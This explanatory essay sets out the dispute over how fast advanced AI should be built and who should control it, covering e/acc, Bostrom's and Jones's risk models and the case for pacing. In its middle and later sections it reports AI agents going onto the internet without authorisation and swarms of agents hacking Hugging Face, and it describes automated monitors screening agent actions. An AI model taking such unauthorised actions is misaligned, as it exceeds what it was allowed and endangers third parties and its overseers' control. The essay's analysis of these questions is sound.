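# Accelerate or slow down, concentrate or spread: the dispute over who should build advanced AI and how fast

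## What do the two sides disagree about?

There are two linked disputes about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first is whether companies and governments should develop AI as fast as they can or hold it back until they know how to make it safe. The second is whether a few companies and states should decide what happens to the technology or whether many people should share that power. People who agree about speed often disagree about control, but press reports often treat the two disputes as one between people who want to go faster and people who want to slow down.

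Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, took a position on both questions in an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*. They asked for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and they defended competition between companies, partly as a way to prevent a concentration of power. In September, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman had said that AI could go very badly in two ways, if people lost control of the future to it or if power gathered in a single person or company. Reducing one of these risks can make the other worse. A government can watch one laboratory far more easily than fifty, but whoever runs that one laboratory then has a great deal of power over everyone else.

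### Basic terms

Both disputes centre on large AI models. A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the weights until its output improves. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and lets customers use the model only through its own service. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time.

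Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are possible future forms of AI. AGI has no agreed definition, but most people who use the term mean AI that does things as well as people or better. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. People who doubt that alignment will succeed in time speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some of them want AI development to stop completely, while others want pacing, a deliberate slowing of the growth in capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Accelerationism, in the current AI debate, is the view that developers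 should build AI as fast as possible with few restrictions.

### Four positions on speed and control

Answers to the two questions can combine in four ways.

| | Control in few hands | Control spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible | A national race project | Effective accelerationism (e/acc) |
| Slower, or faster only in chosen fields | Licensed developers | Defensive, decentralised acceleration (d/acc) |

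Pseudonymous Twitter users started the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022. Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out its founding ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They want fast development by competing firms and experimenters, with no one in charge. Jezos argues that control from above fails because no authority can model a society well enough to steer it, and because corruption at the top damages everything below.

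A national project would move at the same speed but have the opposite structure. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. A larger and more influential group also wants to race, but without a state programme. McQue (2026) calls this group the tech right in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions for the American broadcaster NPR. Its members want the United States to dominate AI ahead of China, with private companies doing the work free of regulation. They fall somewhere between the two upper cells of the map.

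Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes nearest to the slow and concentrated position. He wants a federal law under which state agencies or licensed independent bodies test models and a regulator can ban the release of dangerous ones, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The plan would license independent testers rather than developers, though developers could release only models the regulator had not banned. Amodei does not ask for there to be few developers, but his critics predict that outcome. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, says that small companies cannot absorb the costs of safety regulation, according to an AFP survey of the camps published by eNCA as *Doomers and boosters* (2026).

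Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, holds the remaining position. His programme, d/acc, would speed up defensive and decentralising technologies first, so it is more about choosing what to accelerate than about slowing down.

How fast to build advanced AI and who should build it are separate questions, but an answer to one limits the possible answers to the other. A slowdown needs somebody with the power to inspect AI projects and refuse permission, which leaves fewer people in control of the rules. Publishing a model's weights spreads control, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards, so a later slowdown is harder to enforce. Because frontier training is very expensive, a race may favour whoever has the most capital, even if the competitors favour decentralisation.

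Some writers deny that speed is the real issue. *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, an article in The Dossier by an opponent of the safety camp, argues that the fight is about who will control America's AI future, and that the people who warn of danger want to put themselves and their friends in charge. The article is right that safety rules allocate power, but the motive it alleges fits badly with people who ask every developer to stop, including their own allies.

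### What "centralised" can mean

People also talk past one another about control, because AI has several layers and few actors or many may decide over each:

- chips: who designs, makes and sells the processors;
- training: who chooses what to train, and pays for it;
- weights: who holds a copy of the finished model;
- access: who decides which people may use the model, and for what;
- rules: who sets the obligations that developers and users must meet, and who enforces them.

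Llama 2, which the social media company Meta released in July 2023, was open at some of these layers and closed at others. Meta published the weights, so a developer with suitable hardware could run and modify the model without going through a Meta service. But Meta alone decided what to train and on which data. It trained the model on chips from Nvidia, on which most AI companies depend, as McQue notes. Access was open to nearly everyone, though Meta's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Descriptions of Llama 2 as decentralised AI and as the product of one giant company and its chip supplier could therefore both be accurate. With a closed chatbot such as ChatGPT, almost anyone can open an account, but OpenAI keeps the weights.

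Altman and Amodei appear to be allies and are close on speed, but they disagree on the rules layer. Both published proposals on 30 November 2026 under which developers would have to demonstrate better safeguards before passing certain levels of capability. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the central difference is who decides. OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement among laboratories and gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants the obligation in law.

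### An older word with other meanings

Accelerationism was a term in cultural theory before it had much to do with AI policy. The British theorist Benjamin Noys coined it in 2010 to criticize French thinkers who wanted to push capitalism further in order to get beyond it. The best-known source of this idea is a 1972 passage in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to go further into it, and to "accelerate the process".

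Nick Land, then a philosopher at the University of Warwick, took the idea much further in the 1990s. In 1995 he and Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a collective interested in computing, fiction and the occult. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land explains his view through feedback. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature by correcting every departure from it. Land thinks capitalism does the opposite, because commerce and industry drive each other on and nothing brings them back to a resting point. In his view, the process has no purpose except its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". The philosopher Vincent Lê, in *The No-Human Future* (2026), describes this as a philosophy of human extinction. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing version that would turn capitalist technology against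 capitalism, but Land dismissed it.

Writers disagree about how much e/acc took from Land. Noys (2025) writes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that the movement borrows ideas from Land and from science fiction. Lê stresses the differences between Land and e/acc. Land expected the machine to discard people, while the investor Marc Andreessen, e/acc's most prominent supporter, insists that it works for them and can solve any problem they have. The movement's founding notes partly support both readings. Beff mentions Land only in passing, for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. But he also considers himself a post-humanist and feels no special loyalty to biological life, which is closer to Land's view than anything in Andreessen. Unlike Land, who was indifferent to the result, e/acc's founders recommend acceleration because they think it will produce a greater and wiser civilisation.

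White supremacists also use the word "accelerationism", for attacks that they hope will bring about social collapse and a race war. This use has no substantive connection to the AI debate. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 wrote of accelerationism as a tactic, and in 2024 the head of Australia's security agency named accelerationists among the country's terrorist threats.

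### From e/acc to the dispute of 2026

Beff Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022, and several users replied by asking what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that began by seeking the most effective ways to reduce global poverty and later devoted much of its money and attention to existential risk from AI. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff said that he and a few acquaintances used to meet in online audio rooms to talk about the meaning of life, and that they bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. So e/acc began as a reaction against people who wanted caution. At the end of 2023, *Forbes* identified Beff as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

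By then the debate had spread beyond the audio rooms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. According to a late 2023 primer from NBC Los Angeles, Altman replied that he favoured caution but did not think the letter was the best approach. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it. The statement did not commit anyone to slowing down, which helps explain why the heads of competing laboratories could sign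 it and continue developing AI.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned five days later. Many people saw the affair as a dispute over how fast to develop AI. NBC Los Angeles linked it to directors' worries about the rate of progress, and Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* notes that two directors who voted for the dismissal had ties to effective altruism. The board's stated reason at the time was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that concern about safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. The popular explanation therefore relies more on some directors' known sympathies than on the reasons they gave. Even so, it gave the accelerationists a boost, Émile Torres observed in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and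 the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

The dispute returned with more force in September 2026. Over the preceding two months, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone onto the internet without authorisation. Swarms of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei and other chief executives then called for a slowdown. Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the essay and a delay in Anthropic's own training. The demand for a pause, which in 2023 had come mostly from outside the leading laboratories, now came from the people who ran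 them, and those who objected included some of the laboratories' suppliers and investors.

### Labels and divided camps

"Doomer" and "decel" are labels applied by opponents. McQue describes "doomer" as a term of derision. It suggests someone who is sure of catastrophe, so it misdescribes people who think catastrophe is unlikely but serious enough to justify testing. "Decel" is short for decelerationist. Studio Dirt explains it as a word for de-accelerationists and "de-growthers", a use that groups people who want to delay one technology with people who oppose economic growth in general. The Dossier's article applies "doomer" both to activists who want AI development halted and to Anthropic, a company that builds frontier models and raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November 2026, so readers can learn little from the label about what either wants. Supporters of "e/acc" chose that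 name themselves, though not everyone on the fast side accepts it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called himself a humanist and a techno-optimist.

Occupation does not predict a person's side either. Among company heads, Amodei asks for a slower pace, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia campaigns against it. Altman wrote that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). His colleague Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's essay in favour of limits. Brockman also founded Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who advocate regulation, with Andreessen and the investor Ben Horowitz.

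The scientists are also divided. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work that led to today's AI. According to AFP's survey, Hinton and Bengio led the warnings after ChatGPT appeared, while LeCun has spent years calling such fears overblown. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, belongs to a group that objects to the terms of the argument and would rather talk about harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Torres, writing in Truthdig, places accelerationists and effective altruists about an inch apart on an imaginary map of ideologies, with AI ethics some three feet away. That seems fair as a comparison of what the first two movements hope for in the distant future, but it is much less useful for understanding what they want a government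 to do next year.

Governments and legislators are also divided. President Trump and his advisers mostly favour acceleration, but part of his political base distrusts the companies that would benefit. In September 2026 his former strategist Steve Bannon joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at a conference in Washington to demand restrictions on AI. According to McQue, the two men agreed on little else. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to slow the pace, create a national regulator and cut China off from American AI altogether.

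## Why do accelerationists want AI developed faster?

People give several separate reasons for developing AI faster. The founders of e/acc appeal to physics, and Marc Andreessen appeals to economic history. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, has calculated how many people would die waiting for it. Some economists argue that faster growth would get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Not all of these people would call themselves accelerationists. A reader can also reject the argument from physics and still find the one about deaths hard to dismiss.

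### The argument from physics

Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a theory in 2013 and 2015 about how lifelike structures can arise in matter that an outside source of energy keeps driving, as sunlight drives chemistry on Earth. He started from a result about irreversible processes by another physicist, Gavin Crooks. Take a small system in surroundings at a fixed temperature, and compare the chance that it follows some path with the chance that it follows the same path backwards:

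P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat released during the change, T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. If a change releases 10 kT of heat, its reverse is about 22,000 times less likely, so changes that dissipate a lot of energy are hard to undo. England reasoned that driven matter will tend to get stuck in arrangements that absorbed and dissipated energy well while they were forming. He called this dissipative adaptation. Self-copying is one way to achieve it, because the copies absorb energy too.

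In their founding notes, Beff and his co-author bayeslord go much further, writing that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this tendency and intelligence as a faster version of it. In their view, companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism steers those resources to the ones most useful to civilisation. They advise letting this process adapt by itself and helping it along, which they describe as following the "will of the universe".

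The physics does not support so strong a conclusion. Crooks's equation compares a process with its own reverse, whereas the notes compare one future with another. When England compares two outcomes that could follow from the same start, dissipation is only one factor, along with the energy of each outcome and how easily the system can reach it. The theory also gives minds no special role. A forest fire dissipates energy much faster than the forest did, and an AI that killed everyone and covered the planet in power stations might dissipate more than human civilisation ever has. The founders answer that unconscious "zombie" intelligences are not a worry because they would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. They give no mechanism for this, and England's equations contain no term for consciousness.

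The notes also rely on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, under which the average fitness of a population rises faster when fitness varies more. The founders conclude that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety. But fitness in Fisher's sense means success in leaving offspring, and even creatures with miserable lives can succeed at that. Selection also needs a population in which some members fail and others survive. That is true of startups but not of humanity as a whole, because an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to adapt.

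A reader who commented under the notes made the ethical objection with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer. He tells her it is the will of the universe that her body should feed younger living things, and explains the nitrogen cycle. His facts may all be right, but none of them is a reason for her to die. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that facts alone cannot establish what people ought to do without a premise about what is good. Appealing to inevitability does not help either. If nobody can slow the growth of intelligence, there is no need to recommend speeding it up, and if people can slow it, they need a reason not to.

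Defenders can supply the missing premise by holding that conscious intelligence is good and that more of it is better. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reads Beff this way, citing his statement that a world with less consciousness would have lower value. This premise repairs the logic, but the argument then depends very little on physics. Someone who accepts the premise but thinks consciousness is fragile could argue for a slowdown. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is over whether markets by their nature push AI towards serving people.

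### Markets and technology as the source of welfare

Andreessen made the case for markets in two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* (June) and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October). The manifesto lists Beff and bayeslord among its patron saints, but its main argument is economic. It holds that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are levelling off and resources are limited, only technology can keep growth going indefinitely. Andreessen argues that markets are the best way to choose among technologies because prices combine knowledge that no planner could collect. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. He considers AI the most important technology because intelligence improves every other activity, and in the June essay he promises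 a tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist.

The historical record supports much of this. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, notes that American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870 and that living standards there are about 50 times those of the least developed countries. Few critics deny that technology and markets produced much of this wealth. But people survived the accidents of these past technologies, so the record is weak evidence about one that might kill everybody. Markets also deal poorly with harms to people outside a transaction. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $100 trillion of damage can lose at most a hundredth of that amount, which limits its financial incentive to be careful.

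In the June essay, Andreessen argues that fear of a murderous AI is a category error, because software is not alive and does not want anything. This misses the objection, since a system can do great harm while carrying out a badly specified task, whether or not it wants anything. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody had settled whether they wanted anything. Andreessen's argument about nuclear power is better. The manifesto blames the precautionary principle, the rule that an innovator must first show that a technology is harmless, for stopping the spread of civilian reactors. People breathed coal smoke instead, so caution can kill many people without anyone noticing. But the comparison works best for technologies whose worst accident has a limit, and people who fear superintelligence deny that it is one of them.

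O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, criticize the manifesto less for its faith in technology than for its "blind faith in markets", which they liken to managing twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. As post-growth economists, they also hold that more income does little for people's wellbeing once their needs are met. Many economists dispute this, and it is not an argument against growth in poor countries. But a milder version, that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before, is a standard assumption in economics, and it weakens the case for taking large risks to get richer.

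Andreessen also warns that China would win if America slowed down, which matters only if rivals would not keep to a slowdown. He invests in AI companies, so readers have reason to check his claims carefully. In his manifesto, he claims that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The claim that a slowdown will lead to deaths can be checked numerically.

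### The cost of delay in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is roughly 60 million a year in a world of 8.2 billion, or 0.73%. Suppose that AI could prevent every one of these deaths. A year's delay would then cost the lives of 0.73% of the people now living. In return, safety researchers would get another year to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. If only people now alive count, the delay pays when

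fall in extinction risk > share of deaths AI could prevent × 0.73 percentage points.

| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| 25% | 15 million | 0.18 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points |

The calculation can favour either side. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and thinks a year of work would reduce it to 9%, should want the delay even if AI would abolish death. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should refuse a year's delay on the top row's assumption, because even removing the risk entirely would save fewer people, on average, than would die during the delay. A longer pause would have to reduce the risk by more. At the present death rate, about 7% of people now alive would die in ten years, so a decade's pause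 would have to cut the risk by about seven percentage points.

The sum counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If AI medicine gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took forty from the average person, the top row's threshold would fall by three-quarters, to about 0.18 points. The full threshold applies only if AI can stop ageing, because then an 80-year-old has about as much to lose as anyone else. A pause on the most capable general models need not stop laboratories from using narrower AI to find drugs, and any deaths those systems prevent should not be counted against the pause. On the other side, the sum omits non-fatal suffering and other disasters that a capable AI might help avert. It also assumes that people would use the extra year for safety work that succeeds.

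By far the largest omission is everyone who has not been born.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10^13 stars, and supposed that an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion biological humans around each. On these assumptions, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If future people could also live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. If possible future people count as much as present ones, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

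Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades forfeits a tiny fraction of what a civilisation could achieve, while extinction forfeits all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since ten million years is 1% of a billion. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by just a ten-millionth of a percentage point. That threshold is about seven million times lower than the one for people now alive, and almost any useful safety work would meet it.

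The argument depends on counting a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death, which many philosophers reject. It also does not support giving up on advanced technology, since a permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom noted in the same paper that someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway should put more weight on speed, because those people need advanced technology to arrive while they are alive.

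### Bostrom's case for going faster

The 2026 paper works out that second view in detail. Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, and prefers the comparison with a heart patient who must decide whether to have risky surgery, because people who go without superintelligence will die as well. His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without it and about 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

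(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These are break-even points for average life expectancy, and the model ignores how people feel about gambling everything they have.

A more useful version lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. Solving it gives a rule: launch once the risk has fallen to

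(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ the rate with it, and s the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Say the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then recommend a wait of about eight months, after which the risk is still close to 19%.

Much of this impatience comes from assuming a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which Bostrom uses to give people 40 more years on average. The current rate is 0.73%, because the world's population is fairly young and most people alive today will die decades from now. Using 0.73% in the same formula lengthens the wait in this example from eight months to more than eleven years and lowers the risk at launch to about 6%. That rate is too low for the long run, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Under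 the model's other assumptions, the right wait is somewhere in between, but the very short waits depend partly on a death rate more than three times the current one.

The recommended wait also depends on other assumptions. In the example, it rises to 2.6 years if people discount future years at 3%, but falls to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. With a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice under the basic model is to launch immediately, but if only discounting is added, it is never to launch.

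Bostrom's most elaborate models support a pause, but only late in development. He expects researchers to learn most about safety once the system is finished, because they can then test it directly and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety improves slowly until it arrives and very quickly for a few months afterwards. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to hold the system back for about nine months after it becomes available. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is about 16 months. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It differs considerably from e/acc because it requires developers to hold back a system they could deploy. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone for the recommended time could lose its lead.

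The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), classed the paper as accelerationism and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the online version argued that existing people care about humanity's survival, not only their own lifespans. If everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out happy lives, politicians would call it a catastrophe, yet on the paper's accounting almost nothing would be lost. Another commenter replied that people do not behave as if they cared much about the distant future, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues whose participants, when asked directly, did not find extinction uniquely bad. The infertility example still seems to be a sound objection, because a theory confined to existing people can count their wish for humanity to continue, and the paper's models leave it out.

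Some also worried that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed and retreat to the caveats when challenged. In the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion, a reply defending the paper says that its author would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only existing people. That view might be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each get some say. Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient accepts the risk for himself, whereas launching superintelligence would also endanger people who had refused the risk.

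### Growth as a way out of danger

Accelerationists can also accept that future people matter and argue that speed is safer for them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, develops this argument furthest, building on a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner alone. In their model, better technology raises output and can also raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Society can consume its output or spend part of it on safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk climbs at first and later falls, as some kinds of pollution did in industrial countries. Aschenbrenner calls the period in between a "time of perils", when humanity can already destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

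Faster growth shortens the time until society can make itself safe. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the economy must quadruple first, and that the risk of catastrophe is 0.5% a year until then. At 2% annual growth, this takes 69 years and the total risk is 29%. At 4%, it takes 35 years and the total risk is 16%.

The calculation works for dangers that persist as long as humanity stays at a certain level of technology, such as a nuclear arsenal that might go off in any year, but not for dangers that come with each new step. If each of twenty new generations of AI carries a 1% chance of disaster when developers first switch it on, the total risk is 18% however fast they arrive. If haste raises the chance to 2% each, the total is 33%. Aschenbrenner and Trammell recognise that their result does not hold if acceleration adds enough risk of its own, or if governments fail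 to buy the safety that richer citizens would want. Misaligned AI seems much more like a danger of new steps than of waiting, so the model supports economic growth in general more than it supports faster work on frontier models.

Accelerationists can reply that AI is not the only threat. If a safe superintelligence could end the danger of nuclear war or engineered plagues, each year without it leaves people exposed to those dangers for another year. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) argues for waiting as long as another year's work improves the odds of a safe launch by more than that year's risk of some other catastrophe. If that other risk were 0.1% a year, modest progress would justify waiting. But progress eventually slows, and Binder was surprised by how easily it could become rational to launch with an AI risk of a few percent remaining.

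### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones's 2023 model is used to work out how long to keep running an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but carries a fixed chance each year of ending the world. The model treats growth as a benefit to be weighed against that risk and leaves aside whether growth itself makes people safer.

To compare the two, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, based on Americans' choices about risk. That is about six times average consumption of $40,000. If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the expected loss from running it for a year is 1% of six years' consumption, or 0.06 years' worth. The gain is 0.10, so AI is worth running. But a year of life becomes more valuable as people grow richer, and when it reaches ten times consumption, the loss equals the gain and society should stop. If the risk is 2%,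 the loss is 0.12 from the outset, which exceeds the gain, so society should never start.

At the 1% risk, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. At γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare however rich they already are. At 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit, no matter how much a person consumes.

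| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In the model, a society with γ = 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while one with γ = 2 should stop using AI after less than five years. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% risks, so the model cannot determine the right policy. But it shows that an argument from wealth alone is fragile, because doubling the assumed risk changes the best policy from forty years of AI to none. If γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction.

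Jones finds an important exception if AI also reduces ordinary mortality. Its benefits and harms can then both be measured in lives, and longer life does not lose its value the way extra consumption does. Large risks can therefore be worth taking, even for cautious people who care about the future. This makes the economic case for racing depend heavily on medicine, and much less on the general abundance that Andreessen promises.

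Later work considers options between running AI and shutting it off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow for growth without AI and for safety gains during a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing, and his corrected results support a pause in some cases. Society could also pay for safety directly. Jones uses a value of around $10 million per life, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth about $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of average consumption. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a follow-up paper on how much to spend on safety.

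All these models assume a single planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". People would also disagree about how much risk to accept and how long to wait. By Jones's reasoning, the poor should accept more risk than the rich because extra consumption would benefit them more, and Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have less time to wait. A company deciding on its own has different incentives, because it collects the profit from a successful launch, while almost all the people who would die in a failed one are outside the company.

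## Why do others want it slowed down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

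Amodei's reasons are part of a wider case for caution, which rests on four premises:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than people's means of checking and controlling them.
2. AI does a growing part of the work of building AI, which leaves people less time to catch mistakes.
3. Serious failures have already happened.
4. Commercial rivalry makes companies less careful.

If these premises are true, extra time before much more capable systems arrive is worth having. People can accept this argument without believing that AI will probably kill everyone. But some of the premises have much better evidence than others.

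### Can people still check what AI does?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the worry about checking as a difference:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t that could have serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop those systems. If capabilities grow faster than control, the gap G widens. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G, and a widening gap does not prove that today's safeguards are too weak. But there is some evidence about whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

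Models have outgrown several tests of their abilities. One of these, CORE-Bench, requires a model to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. It put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Once every new model passes a test, the results no longer help a developer decide which model needs stronger safeguards.

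Companies also rely on AI to supervise AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor screened each action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. No human staff could screen a billion actions a month, so automated checking does let control grow along with capability, but the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones the monitor let through.

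### How much of AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, attempts to measure the company's own use of AI. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none of it was fully autonomous.

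According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Because Claude was assessing its own contribution, a systematic error in its view of that contribution would affect the result.

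The share of tasks AI does also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI also made people 1.5 times faster at the remaining 74%, the process would be about twice as fast. The 26% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the pace has even doubled. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had reported in June an eightfold increase in lines of code, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. The company did not separate progress due to AI doing research from progress due to more compute, more data and human effort.

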